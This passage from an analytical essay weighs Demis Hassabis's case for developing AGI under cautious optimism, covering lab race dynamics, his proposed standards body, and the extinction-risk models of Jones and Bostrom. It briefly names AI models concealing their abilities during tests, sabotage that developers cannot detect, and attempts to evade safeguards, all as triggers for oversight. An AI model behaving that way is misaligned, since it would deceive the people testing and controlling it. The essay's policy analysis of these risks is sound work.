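4. Without AI, humanity would struggle with its other problems, such as ageing and climate change.
5. Research can define the risks more precisely and reduce them.

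He concludes that people should go ahead, with about ten times as much research on the risks.

Of these premises, only the ones about AGI's benefits and humanity's other problems favour going ahead. Uncertainty about the systems and the hope that research will make them safer support waiting just as well. The premise about other problems matters because it implies that stopping would also be risky.

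However, Hassabis has given a good reason to doubt that those problems require AGI soon. He told Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, that he would ideally have built AGI in a project like CERN, even if it had arrived ten years later. In the conversation, which McDowell (2026) introduces, he said society could have benefited in the meantime, because researchers could have turned parts of the work into specialised systems like AlphaFold. If so, disease and climate change are reasons to build such systems quickly while taking longer over AGI.

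He thinks competition prevents this. He described the laboratories to Levin as in a "prisoners' dilemma", where each party gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they cooperated. A laboratory that takes extra time over safety falls behind one that doesn't. He added that every laboratory wants to avoid a catastrophe, but this doesn't remove the incentive to hurry.

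The argument for going ahead therefore has an unstated premise, that one careful laboratory can't make the world safer by stopping. That may be true, but it depends on how rivals would respond, and the prospect of curing cancer is not evidence for it.

### Davos and the July essay

Hassabis discussed the pace of AI with Dario Amodei at Davos in January 2026. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he says it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace", even slower than his own forecast, so that society could get things right, which would take coordination. He thought the technical safety problem was "very tractable" given enough time and collaboration, but warned that people might not get either.

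The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, suggested that everyone should hope AGI takes longer. "I would prefer that," Hassabis said. "I think that would be better for the world." She pointed out that the two men could do something about it.

Amodei also preferred Hassabis's slower timeline, but he had already explained that he thought they couldn't slow down because rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China. The pace would then be up to him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

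Six months later Hassabis was more worried. In his July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that he was confident people could deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". He added: "Currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that." He said progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology, but still called cautious optimism "the sensible and correct strategy". He gave no probability of catastrophe.

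He proposed that the United States set up a standards body for the most advanced models, with industry providing most of the money. He took as his example the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. His plan has several stages:

- The body would set benchmarks that define a "frontier" model. Models below that level, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.
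- Laboratories would at first volunteer their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get round safeguards.
- Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market, wherever its developer was based.
- If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

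Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Hassabis wanted the watchdog to start work before the end of the year. He expected that within 18 months open models, which no government could control, might have today's hacking abilities and pose much graver biological and nuclear threats. He had spent months briefing the US administration, European officials and other laboratory heads, so the proposal was not only a reaction to events that summer.

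The power to coordinate a slowdown best addresses the admission in Hassabis's essay, because it would give the laboratories a way out of the prisoners' dilemma. It is also the vaguest part of his proposal, since he would allow a slowdown "if deemed necessary" but doesn't say what evidence would make it necessary or how long it would last. Testing shortly before release also comes late for a system that is already dangerous inside the laboratory.

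Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* reports that in February 2025 Hassabis said rules for AI had to be international, but that this seemed "very difficult for the world to do". He gave the climate as a discouraging example. By 2026 he proposed that one country begin and hope that others would follow.

### Those who would stop and those who would not slow down

Some critics think a non-negligible chance of extinction rules out going ahead. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nations should ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Bostrom reports that others want an indefinite moratorium even if the odds of disaster are much lower,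 because they think exposing the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would be wildly irresponsible.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton signed it.

The idea that people should consent to the risks they bear has a precedent in safety regulation. HSE wrote that the final judgement on a risk belongs to "the people who have to bear the risks", with experts advising them. Hassabis made a similar point about AI when he told Axios in 2025 that the people affected should have a say in how companies deploy it. The objection is that these people have had hardly any influence over the decision to build it.

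It is harder to say what would count as consent, because people's interests differ. Bostrom points out that someone old or seriously ill has less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than someone young and healthy. HSE would settle such conflicts through public discussion and representative institutions, as countries do with other large risks. No such institution has the authority to do this for a danger to everyone on earth.

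Requiring proof of safety can also be too strict. HSE insists that "there is no such thing as 'nil risk'", and it licenses nuclear power stations that could have accidents. Requiring certainty would amount to a permanent ban. Proof could instead mean strong evidence that the risk is below some limit, but then somebody has to choose the limit, and people are again arguing about a number.

People at the opposite extreme think the danger is too speculative to justify slowing useful work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses several versions of this view. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Another is that a catastrophe would need many steps, so people would have plenty of chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose measures that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

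The point about chances to intervene has some merit, but people can only intervene when they notice a problem, and models are becoming harder to monitor. The charge of speculation also applies to forecasts of abundance, since nobody has seen AGI cure a disease or double an economy's growth. Anyone who dismisses forecasts of extinction for lack of evidence should hold these forecasts to the same standard.

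Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, for example, or governments could build an oppressive apparatus to enforce the ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, progress could be explosive when the pause ended. These risks are reasons to design a pause well, and some of them also apply to the slowdown Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to arrange.

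### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has worked out how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, first supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the historical American rate, but that each year of using it carries some chance of killing everyone. People should continue as long as:

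yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

The calculation values a year of life at roughly six times average annual consumption, because Americans behave as if a year were worth about $250,000. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. People should use the AI if the risk is 1%, but shut it down immediately if it is 2%. Jones calls both figures "completely made up", but hardly any forecaster could reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

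Even if the risk of extinction is 1% a year, people shouldn't use the AI forever, because as they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total chance is 4%.

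Jones called the first result "surprising" in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". If so, the people building AI might sincerely choose a gamble that most of the public would refuse.

His second model is closer to the choice Hassabis describes. AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start, and if humanity survives, everybody benefits. The highest risk worth taking is:

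cutoff = 1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future if AI goes well)

With γ at 2, the future is worth 325 without AI and 342 with it, in arbitrary units, so the cutoff is only 4.9%. The cutoff is low because people would get 2% richer each year even without AI, and even enormous wealth on top of that adds little to the value of being alive. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the future with AI is worth 458 and the cutoff rises to 29%.

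| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than unlimited wealth does. This supports Hassabis's emphasis on curing disease, although he would still have to show that doing so requires AGI.

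The table also shows why the size of a non-negligible risk matters, since Legg's two figures can lead to opposite decisions. With a γ of 2 and longer lives, 5% is well within the limit and 50% is far over it. Without longer lives, even 5% is slightly over the limit.

In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would find extinction worse. He also leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which Hassabis says he wants.

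### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom includes waiting. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette and prefers to compare it with risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if all goes well, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy if:

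(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

What such a risk justifies depends even more on whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who already exist, so the loss of all future generations has no weight. In 2003 he had argued that if future people count, even very long delays could be worthwhile to reduce the risk of extinction. In an online discussion of the paper, he said he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, and wanted to examine one part of a complicated question at a time. A critic there expected people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration anyway. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström read it largely that way, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls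 such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The part most relevant to Hassabis concerns timing. Every year of waiting lets researchers reduce the risk, but some people die who might have lived for centuries. In Bostrom's basic version, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate with it (1 in 1,400), and r measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. Applying the formula to Legg's two figures gives very different advice:

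| Safety work reduces the remaining risk by | Launch when the risk falls to | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 19% | Launch at once | Wait about 9 years |
| 50% a year | 3.4% | Wait about 7 months | Wait about 4 years |

The decision therefore also depends on how much safer each year of waiting would make AI. Hassabis seems to think waiting would make it much safer, since he calls the technical problem very tractable given time. He hasn't put a number on this either, but laboratories could learn something about it by recording how quickly their safety methods improve.

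Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hassabis similarly hopes that scientists will complete the last steps carefully together. But a leading laboratory can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, which Bostrom estimates at a few months.

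How much risk is acceptable also depends on the decision-maker's interests. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But people who care mainly about their own survival should accept higher risks than humanity should, because they lose nothing if later generations never exist. They might even deploy AGI sooner if safety methods improved.

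### Whether cautious optimism can be judged without a figure

Hassabis can defend the cautious half of the policy without a p(doom). Suppose the chance of extinction is only 0.01%, and ten times as much research would remove a hundredth of that risk. That would save 8,300 lives on average. Jones values an American life at about $10 million, so even at a tenth of that, the research would be worth $8.3 billion. Hassabis still needs some reason to think the research would work, and Legg warned Kruel in 2011 that money alone might achieve little.

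Going ahead, by contrast, is justified only if the risk is below some limit, and "non-negligible" covers values on both sides of every limit in Jones's table. Hassabis would not need to give an exact figure, because a defensible upper bound of 1% would satisfy every case in the table. If the risk were at least 30%, anyone with a γ of 2 or 3 should refuse. Between 1% and 30%, the answer depends on what AGI would do for people's lives and how much they would gain by waiting.

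Part of his argument can be tested without estimating the probability of catastrophe. In July he wrote that people could address the technical risks only if they took enough time, and that they were not taking it. If both statements are true, he has a case for slowing down, and the prospect of cures doesn't justify the present pace. The remaining argument for that pace is that a laboratory that slowed down alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. To assess that claim, outsiders would need to know how large the lead is, how much more dangerous the rivals are and whether they would agree to slow down too.

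Hassabis could also specify what would trigger the slowdown he has proposed. For example, the standards body could announce that it would halt larger training runs if a frontier model concealed its abilities during tests, or if developers could no longer detect deliberate sabotage. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 20% could agree to that rule, and everyone could see whether the laboratories followed it.
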